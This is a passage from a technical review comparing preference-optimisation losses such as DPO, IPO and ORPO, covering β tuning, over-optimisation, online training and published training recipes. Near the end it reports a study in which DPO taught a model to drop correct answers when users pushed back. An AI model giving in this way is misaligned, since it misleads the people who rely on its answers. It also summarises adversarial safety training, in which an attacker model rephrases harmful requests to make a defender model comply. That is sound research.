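| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | | 35.6% |

With 500 summaries, a win rate of 91% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the test can't separate the first seven methods. A better method would also be hard to detect, because a win rate of 92% leaves little room for improvement.

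For the harder task of general chat, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the UltraChat dialogues and then trained it on UltraFeedback. On Arena-Hard, the four pairwise methods won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons, compared with 13.5% to 17.3% for the four pointwise methods and 2.6% for the model without preference training. ORPO did best overall. The pairwise methods also beat all the pointwise ones on Mistral 7B, where IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO led on Arena-Hard.

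Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so chance alone would produce a perfect separation in a given direction once in 70 times, a p-value of 0.014. Gorbatovski and colleagues found this value, the lowest possible in this test, on every metric for the 8B model. With Llama 3.2 3B, the results on chat were mixed.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because pointwise losses keep changing the average score of all the responses to a prompt, which takes up capacity that the network could use for difficult pairs. Pairwise losses don't depend on this average. On easy tasks the network has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones it has too little for either type of loss to do well, so the gap should appear on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

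Pairwise losses constrain only the difference between the two responses' rewards, so they also permit likelihood displacement, but this evidently did not put them at a disadvantage here. The grouping is imperfect, though, because Cal-DPO also contains a pairwise logistic term and the eight losses differ in other ways.

### Quality at a given distance from the reference

Plotting each method's quality against its KL divergence from the reference policy shows whether one loss is better or has only moved the policy by a more suitable amount. A single score per method can't distinguish between these explanations.

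In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters so that true quality would be easy to measure. The gold model labelled the data used to train a second reward model. They then optimised a policy against the second model while tracking the gold score. As optimisation continues, the gold score can fall even though the second model's score is still rising.

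Tang and colleagues adapted this design to the six GPO losses. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model and used it to relabel a dataset of summaries, so its judgements served as the ground truth. They then trained much smaller T5 policies on the new labels for 20,000 steps, with two learning rates and values of β from 0.01 to 100. Every 2,000 steps, they used the preference model to compare each policy's summaries with those of a strong fixed policy trained online using the same preference model. The comparison used 256 prompts from the training set, so it doesn't test performance on new posts.

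For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The peaks were about equally high and occurred at about the same divergence. Any of the losses could therefore reach roughly the same quality with a suitable β and number of steps.

The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the first two losses regularising more strongly at a given β, but their theory predicts only a twofold difference between DPO and IPO near the reference policy.

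These values are rough. They come from the 90th percentile of win rates recorded during training, and the text also describes a β of about 1 as best overall for the logistic loss. With β = 0.01, DPO quickly diverged far from its starting point and its quality fell. With β = 100, the policy stayed so close to its starting point that it could hardly improve.

Tang and colleagues also trained models on the original human labels and asked a prompted PaLM 2 model to compare 2,000 summaries with those of the supervised model. The best β was now between 0.1 and 1 for almost every loss, and the losses again had similar peak performance. When they compared the losses directly at β = 0.1, most performed about equally. The choice of β seemed to matter more than the choice of loss.

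The best range of β moved by a factor of 10 or more between the two tests, but the cause is unclear because the labels, the judge and the opponent all changed. Human labels conflict more often than a single model's labels. This reduces the optimal scaled margin, so a smaller β may be needed to move the policy equally far.

### How soon does quality start to fall?

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied over-optimisation in larger models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each loss. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset, after one epoch and at four earlier checkpoints.

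With all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When β was small, most 6.9B runs reached their best win rate within the first 25% of the epoch, then got worse as the divergence grew. This decline starts too early to be caused by repeated training on the same labels. A more likely cause is that the policy had moved towards responses that the comparisons didn't cover.

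Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which chooses among three actions at each step, on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. Under all three losses, both sequences lost probability during training, and sequences outside the data gained a substantial share of the probability.

Model size had a strong effect. At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from its reference than the 6.9B model did, and it began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with IPO. DPO and SLiC performed similarly.

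IPO's advantage here comes partly from how the comparison was set up. At the same β, IPO regularises more strongly, so its divergence should be lower. Tang and colleagues compared the losses at equal divergence and found no clear advantage in peak quality. IPO may still be easier to use, because a β that is slightly too small does less damage.

To describe the curves, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from the work on reward models:

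R(d) = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL

Here R is the gain in quality, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain is largest when log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero when log d = a/b. By this formula, a policy has lost its entire gain once d is e times its value at the peak, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

With GPT-4 win rates in place of the true reward, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well as the formula, so the results support using the square root more than they support the formula itself.

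The usual training statistics didn't show where the win rate peaked. For DPO and SLiC, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly was almost unrelated to the win rate. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. The training loss was no more useful. A fall in the likelihood of the preferred responses wasn't a reliable sign of decline either, because win rates first rose as that likelihood fell and declined only later.

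Controlling length did not remove over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO on the 2.8B model. The penalty raised the length-corrected win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell as divergence increased, and at low divergence the penalised model did worse than ordinary DPO. Weaker models also relied more on length. In the 1B model, response length explained much more of the variation in implicit reward than in the two larger models.

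### Why published rankings disagree

The treatment of ORPO shows how the training procedure and length control can each change the order. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with ORPO's original single stage, with ORPO's preference term after separate supervised fine-tuning, and with DPO after the same fine-tuning:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
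|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO, single stage | 14.8% | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| ORPO, separate stages | 24.1% | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| DPO | 23.4% | 20.0% | 17.5% |

ORPO would rank far behind DPO in a comparison that used the original procedure. With separate stages, ORPO has the higher win rate after correcting for length, and DPO has the higher uncorrected win rate. Neither lead is much larger than the measurement error, so the two methods are close to tied.

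Tuning β can matter even more. ORPO and ASFT originally had no such parameter, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added β and tuned it on the summarisation task, ORPO's win rate rose by 7.0 points and ASFT's rose by 43.4 points to 87.2%. Without β, ASFT would have seemed less than half as good as DPO.

Baselines often get much less attention. *GAW-PO* lists one fixed configuration for each of its baselines, all trained for one epoch. The IPO paper gives no recipe for language models, so *GAW-PO* sets τ = 0.1 to match DPO's β. That τ corresponds to β = 0.2 in GPO's notation, and nothing suggests that it is the best value for that model. SimPO did not learn at all with the learning rate from its official implementation, so *GAW-PO* doubles it. Published settings may therefore fail on a new model even when researchers copy them exactly.

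Differences in code can have the same effect as differences in tuning. IPO's target applies to the log probability of a whole response, which is a sum over tokens, but some implementations use the average log probability per token. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a target of 5 for the averages equals a target of 1,000 for the sums. Hugging Face's 2024 comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO originally used sums in the IPO loss. After consulting IPO's inventors, its researchers switched to averages and repeated the experiments, and IPO then performed about as well as DPO and better than KTO.

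Rankings also depend on how much supervised fine-tuning the starting model has had. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of UltraChat data used for this step from 1% to 100%. With 1–5% of the data, DPO and IPO did better than most other methods. ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO at 3% but was among the weakest methods at 100%. With about 10% of the data, most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score.

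These effects make a single paper's ranking hard to interpret. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO, which beat IPO, when they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. When Gorbatovski and colleagues ran tests with the same model and dataset, IPO had the best length-controlled win rate.

### Choosing β

The experiments give only a range of β to search. For DPO, the best β was between 0.1 and 1 on human summarisation labels and possibly as high as 10 on labels from a single model. A first search can use values a factor of 3 to 10 apart, followed by smaller steps around the best one. IPO needs a separate search, which should start with checking whether the code uses β or τ and whether it averages over tokens. Useful values of β are much larger for SimPO than for DPO.

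β also interacts with the length of training. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, runs with neighbouring values of β passed through similar combinations of divergence and quality at different times. A run with a small β may look bad at the end of an epoch even though it was good after a quarter of it. Developers should therefore save several checkpoints from each run, especially with small models, which drift further. The learning rate affects how quickly a run passes its peak, so it belongs in the same search.

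The loss on held-out pairs can reveal overconfident margins, but it can't reliably identify the best policy. Doing so requires generating responses at each checkpoint, using them to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model, and having a judge compare their quality, with a correction for length. If the win rate is still rising at the largest divergence tested, a smaller β or longer training is worth trying. If it peaks early and then falls, the developer can stop training at the peak or increase β.

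Some newer methods try to make this search easier. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes α-DPO as a method that interpolates between SimPO (α = 0) and DPO (α = 1) and aims to make results less sensitive to β and γ. *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces SimPO's β and γ with a single threshold, which developers set from a quantile of the reward gaps measured before training. It reports better results and less sensitivity to settings. A fair test of that claim would run a full search over β, learning rate and stopping time for the older losses, then compare the chosen models on new prompts with a judge not used in the search.

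## When is a fixed preference dataset not enough?

Careful tuning helps an offline loss make better use of its dataset, but it can't add responses that the dataset lacks. Online training draws new responses from the current policy, and a reward model, a preference model or a judge labels them. Controlled comparisons generally favour online training, though it needs much more computation. Many developers now use both, running DPO on stored pairs first and then reinforcement learning on new responses.

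### The same loss with fresh samples

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of fresh samples by training with the IPO loss both offline and online. The offline runs used stored preference pairs. In the online runs, the current policy generated two responses to each prompt, and a preference model (a network that compares two responses directly) chose the better one. They trained this model on the same stored pairs, so the online runs had no extra information about what raters want.

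As in the GPO experiments, an 11-billion-parameter model stood in for the raters. The policies and the online preference model had 770 million parameters each. The four tasks were Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. On every task, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. Online training reached a higher peak than offline training and generally produced better results at the same divergence. The gap between the two methods was largest for summaries and helpful dialogue. Tuning is unlikely to explain it, because Tang and colleagues searched over learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline runs but used one configuration online. They did not match the two methods for computation.

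Online training might do better because it covers more responses. Researchers tested this by saving every pair from an online run and training a new policy on the saved pairs. Training on them in their original order repeats the online run exactly. Shuffling them keeps the same responses and labels, but the new policy then did little better than one trained on the ordinary dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling, however, did no harm. A pair therefore seems most useful while the policy is likely to write such responses.

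Training offline on better responses did not close the gap either. Policies trained on pairs generated by the final online policies improved only slightly on the starting model. Tang and colleagues see this as conflicting with theory, because they expect the optimal policy to improve on the policy that generated the data. However, IPO's optimum reweights the reference policy's probabilities, so if the reference is weak and the regularisation strong, the optimum can be worse than the policy that generated the data.

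The preference model ranked about 70–90% of its training pairs correctly, whereas the offline policies peaked at about 70%. Accuracy on stored pairs hardly predicted the quality of a policy's own responses. The online policies produced better responses than the offline ones, even though they ranked slightly under half of the stored pairs correctly. The probability of the stored preferred responses also fell in every type of run, and fell most in the offline runs.

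To test whether the loss was responsible, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised fine-tuning on the better response in each pair. Most of the gap remained, and online training still did better on most tasks, though on Chatbot Arena offline training was about as good or slightly better. With this loss, offline training on the shuffled online pairs matched online training, so coverage does explain the gap in this case. The team tried only these two losses, but they expect DPO and similar losses to behave like IPO because the GPO experiments showed similar patterns for all of them.

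Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between offline and online training but did not close it. On two of the three tasks tested, offline training on the shuffled online pairs came much closer to online training. Offline training on the original pairs caught up more slowly as policy size increased.

Including responses from the starting model did help. Tang and colleagues built one dataset by pairing the starting model's responses with those of an online policy after 800 steps, and another by pairing that policy's responses at 800 and 4,000 steps. Both datasets contrast an earlier policy with a later one, but offline training worked better on the first dataset. The original dataset was also hard to improve on. They had fine-tuned the starting model on that dataset's responses, so it could already generate similar ones.

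### DPO against PPO

PPO differs from DPO in its loss as well as its samples, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the value of fresh data. The result also depends on how well researchers implement PPO. DPO's inventors found that it outperformed PPO in their 2023 experiments. In 2024, Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that PPO performed better. Tang and colleagues note that this study concentrated on improving PPO's implementation. Hamish Ivison and colleagues also found that PPO performed better that year, but better preference data improved their models more than switching from DPO to PPO.

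### Repeating DPO on new pairs

Developers can also collect fresh data in rounds. They sample two or more responses per prompt from the current model, have people or another model label them, run DPO on the new pairs, and repeat with the resulting model. Each round is offline, but its data come from the latest model. The ranked version of SLiC-HF, which trained on labelled samples from the fine-tuned model, amounts to a single round. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* cites several studies in which repeated rounds outperformed purely offline training. Light shuffling did no harm in Tang and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the data can be slightly out of date.

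Training on newly generated responses instead of a fixed dataset takes more computation, mainly to generate the text. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used about five times as much computation for generating responses as for training on them, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model. These models write long chains of reasoning, averaging more than 10,000 tokens, so the ratio should be lower for short answers.

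### Online IPO as a game

In online IPO, the current policy generates both responses in each pair, and a preference model estimates the probability p that the first is better. The loss is p times the IPO loss with the first response preferred, plus (1 − p) times the IPO loss with the second preferred.

Offline, IPO's optimum depends on each response's average win rate against the behaviour policy μ. Online, the current policy takes the place of μ. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* shows that training can then settle only at a policy that satisfies

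π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(w_π(y)/τ)

where w_π(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π itself.

Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy and receives the probability that its response beats the other player's, minus τ times its own KL divergence from the reference, plus τ times the other player's divergence. A player can't affect the last term, so the best reply to an opponent who plays μ is the offline IPO optimum for data from μ. A policy that satisfies the equation is the best reply to itself, so when both players use it, neither can gain by switching.

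An earlier example shows how much the source of the pairs can matter. Raters prefer C to A 60% of the time, C to B 85% of the time and A to B 99% of the time. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, IPO has these optima:

| Source of both responses | A's win rate | C's win rate | Optimal probability of A | Optimal probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% B, 10% A, 10% C | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
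| Uniform | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| The optimal policy itself | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

If a fixed dataset contains many examples of a weak response B, training on it favours a response A that is preferred to B very often. Under online training, B almost disappears from the data, so the comparison between A and a third response, C, determines which response training favours.

Online DPO does not generally settle at this equilibrium. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, online DPO can settle at the RLHF optimum, as offline DPO can. With two responses, it can settle at the equilibrium of the game only if raters are evenly split between them.

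*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* also tests the online losses, using 770-million-parameter policies that summarise news articles. A 3-billion-parameter preference model, fitted to human comparisons of Reddit summaries, labelled the policies' samples, and PaLM 2 judged the results. Online IPO beat online DPO and online SLiC each 61% of the time, and beat a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning 79% of the time. The last figure probably overstates the difference, because the researchers chose the settings for the other methods by their win rates against that fixed policy. Online IPO's lead over online DPO is larger than in most offline comparisons, but it comes from one task.

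The online versions of DPO and IPO also did much better than the offline versions. According to the paper, this setting strongly favours online training because the starting policy could already write good summaries. The online runs also trained on prompts from the same collection of news articles as the test.

IPO-MD, a variant introduced in the same paper, draws its pairs from a mixture of the current policy and the reference. The exact mixture multiplies powers of the two policies' probabilities for whole responses, but the method approximates it by mixing the two models' scores for each next token. IPO-MD and online IPO performed about equally well.

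### Which samples make the best response win?

In the example, a majority prefers C to every alternative. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* shows that, with a uniform reference, no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO give such a response the highest probability for all possible preferences. For any particular set of preferences, some distribution does, but choosing it requires knowing something about those preferences in advance. The paper's construction samples better responses more often, as a well-trained model tends to do.

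The order of the responses is safe if preferences get stronger with distance in the ranking. That is, if one response ranks above a second and the second above a third, the majority for the first over the third is at least as large as the other two majorities. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this condition. The example with the 99% majority does not, because only 85% of raters prefer the top response, C, to the bottom response, B.

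Even when the choice of samples doesn't change how the responses rank, it affects the gaps between their average win rates. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, A's average win rate is 0.20 higher than B's under uniform sampling, and 0.23 higher when the pairs come from the DPO optimum, which favours A. IPO then moves more probability to A, so the next set of samples will contain A more often.

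### Training repeatedly on a model's own outputs

The same paper follows this feedback over many rounds. At the start of each round, developers choose how much of the new data comes from the current policy and how far to move the reference towards that policy. The paper assumes that training then reaches the exact IPO optimum for those choices.

Replacing the reference after each round can make the policy collapse onto one response. Suppose 80% of raters prefer y₁ to the only alternative, y₂. The average win rate of y₁ is then 0.3 higher than that of y₂, whatever the source of the pairs, so with τ = 0.5 each round multiplies the odds of y₁ under the reference by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Starting from a uniform reference, y₁ has a probability of 65% after every round if the reference stays fixed, but 99.8% after ten rounds if the latest policy always becomes the new reference. The KL penalty then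 no longer preserves variety, because it is measured from a more extreme policy each round, though this may suit a developer who wants only the majority's choice.

A fixed reference prevents complete collapse in this setting, but the policy can still become nearly deterministic if τ is small and most of the data comes from the current policy. If developers keep replacing the reference, starting with a more varied one doesn't prevent collapse, because the initial reference's influence fades over successive rounds.

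Preference cycles cause a different problem because they can stop repeated training from converging. In the earlier cycle, 70% of raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the policy favours A, most new comparisons are against A, so C gets the best win rate and the next policy favours C. B then has the advantage. The uniform policy is an equilibrium, but with a fixed uniform reference and data only from the current policy, the policy keeps oscillating around it if τ is below about 0.115. If half the data comes from a fixed uniform source instead, the threshold falls to about 0.058. If the latest policy always becomes the reference and any of the data comes from it, the equilibrium is unstable at every τ.

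The paper also shows that, for this cycle with a fixed reference and only fresh data, any τ above about 0.173 guarantees that the policies converge to a single limit. Keeping the original reference, regularising more strongly and mixing in older data all make convergence easier to guarantee. An analysis of DPO in the appendix reaches similar conclusions.

These results describe a simplified process, and the experiments simulated preferences among four responses without training a language model. The preference probabilities came from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates responses on several qualities, with each pair of responses compared on one randomly chosen quality. This method can create cycles even when raters rank the responses consistently on each quality. It produced 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 in which preferences got stronger with distance in the ranking. Moving the reference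 more or regularising less led to stronger oscillation in the cyclic sets and more collapse in the others.

### DPO in published training recipes

*WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which data developers used in post-training, describes the three typical stages of post-training as supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The open models Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 were all trained in this order, with DPO on a dataset prepared in advance and reinforcement learning mainly on tasks with checkable answers.

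For Tülu 3's preference pairs, a GPT model judged responses from a pool of models that included the one being trained (Blank, Ying and colleagues, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). For OLMo 2, GPT-4o rated responses on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). After the first round of reinforcement learning, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was worse at mathematics than an earlier development version, so the developers ran two more rounds on mathematics problems.

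The reasoning version of Olmo 3 needs no judge for its pairs, because the larger of the two Qwen 3 models mentioned earlier writes every preferred response and the smaller writes every rejected one. The developers prepared 200,000 such pairs and trained for one epoch, after searching over learning rates and dataset sizes. Further supervised fine-tuning on the larger Qwen model's responses made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO on the contrast between the two models improved it. These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage:

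| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

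On the first three benchmarks, most of the total improvement came at the DPO stage. On the two tests of instruction following, DPO lowered the score and reinforcement learning then raised it well above its level before DPO. Reinforcement learning also improved the model more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. The gains from reinforcement learning don't isolate the value of fresh samples, because the checks on answers also supply information that the preference pairs lack.

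Longer reinforcement learning kept helping on most of these tests. Going from 750 to 2,300 steps produced Olmo 3.1, which scored 78.1 on AIME 2025 and 68.1 on IFBench. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell back to 69.1, the same as before DPO.

Olmo 3's success with other models' responses seems to contradict Tang and colleagues, who found that offline training worked best with responses close to the starting model's. This may be because many of Olmo 3's supervised examples came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model by Qwen's developers, so Qwen 3's responses may not have been very different from Olmo 3's own.

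### What else the pairs can teach

When one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, DPO can pass on any consistent difference between them. Blank and colleagues studied this in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, whose DPO data combines pairs from two Qwen models with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. They asked the model factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that its answer was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after reinforcement learning.

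The dataset contained no clear examples of giving in to pressure, but the larger Qwen model did so 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained Olmo 3 only on pairs from these two models, with the larger model's responses preferred, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

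Changing the loss did not help. KTO, SimPO, ORPO and two versions of APO raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. So did a method that Blank and colleagues call IPO. They cite Garg and colleagues' Implicit Preference Optimization for it, so it is unclear whether they used the squared loss. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. The source of the pairs mattered more. Tülu 3's original DPO stage, which used responses from many models, slightly lowered the rate, but rerunning that stage on pairs from the two Qwen models more than doubled the rate.

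### Newer recipes

Some recipes from 2026 change the order of the training stages. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a model designed for continual training, skips the separate supervised stage and adds a supervised element to DPO where a task needs it. Two DPO stages come before reinforcement learning. The first covers a broad mixture of tasks, and the second uses synthetic preference data for research tasks that require many steps. According to the paper, stored preference data can teach such things as output formats and the model's identity with fewer resources than reinforcement learning.

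*Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model trained first to match a teacher model's token probabilities, then with one epoch of length-normalised DPO on stored pairs, and finally with alternating periods of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. In this recipe, offline preference training prepares the model for online training.

### When the prompts change too

A fixed dataset also has fixed prompts, which is a particular problem in safety training because people who want harmful answers can rephrase a request until the model complies. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The Attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests without changing their meaning, and the Defender answers them. A third model compares pairs of the Defender's answers. It picks the one that better redirects the user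 to safe, related information if the request is harmful, and the more helpful one if it is harmless.

The Attacker succeeds if the Defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Paulus and colleagues did not simply reverse the Defender's preferences, because the Attacker could then win by making the Defender write nonsense.

One version of their method uses IPO's squared loss and, like IPO-MD, samples from a mixture of the current and reference models. In practice, both the squared and the logistic versions sample from a running average of each model's recent weights. Paulus and colleagues report that training was significantly more stable with these slightly outdated samples than with samples from the current models alone.
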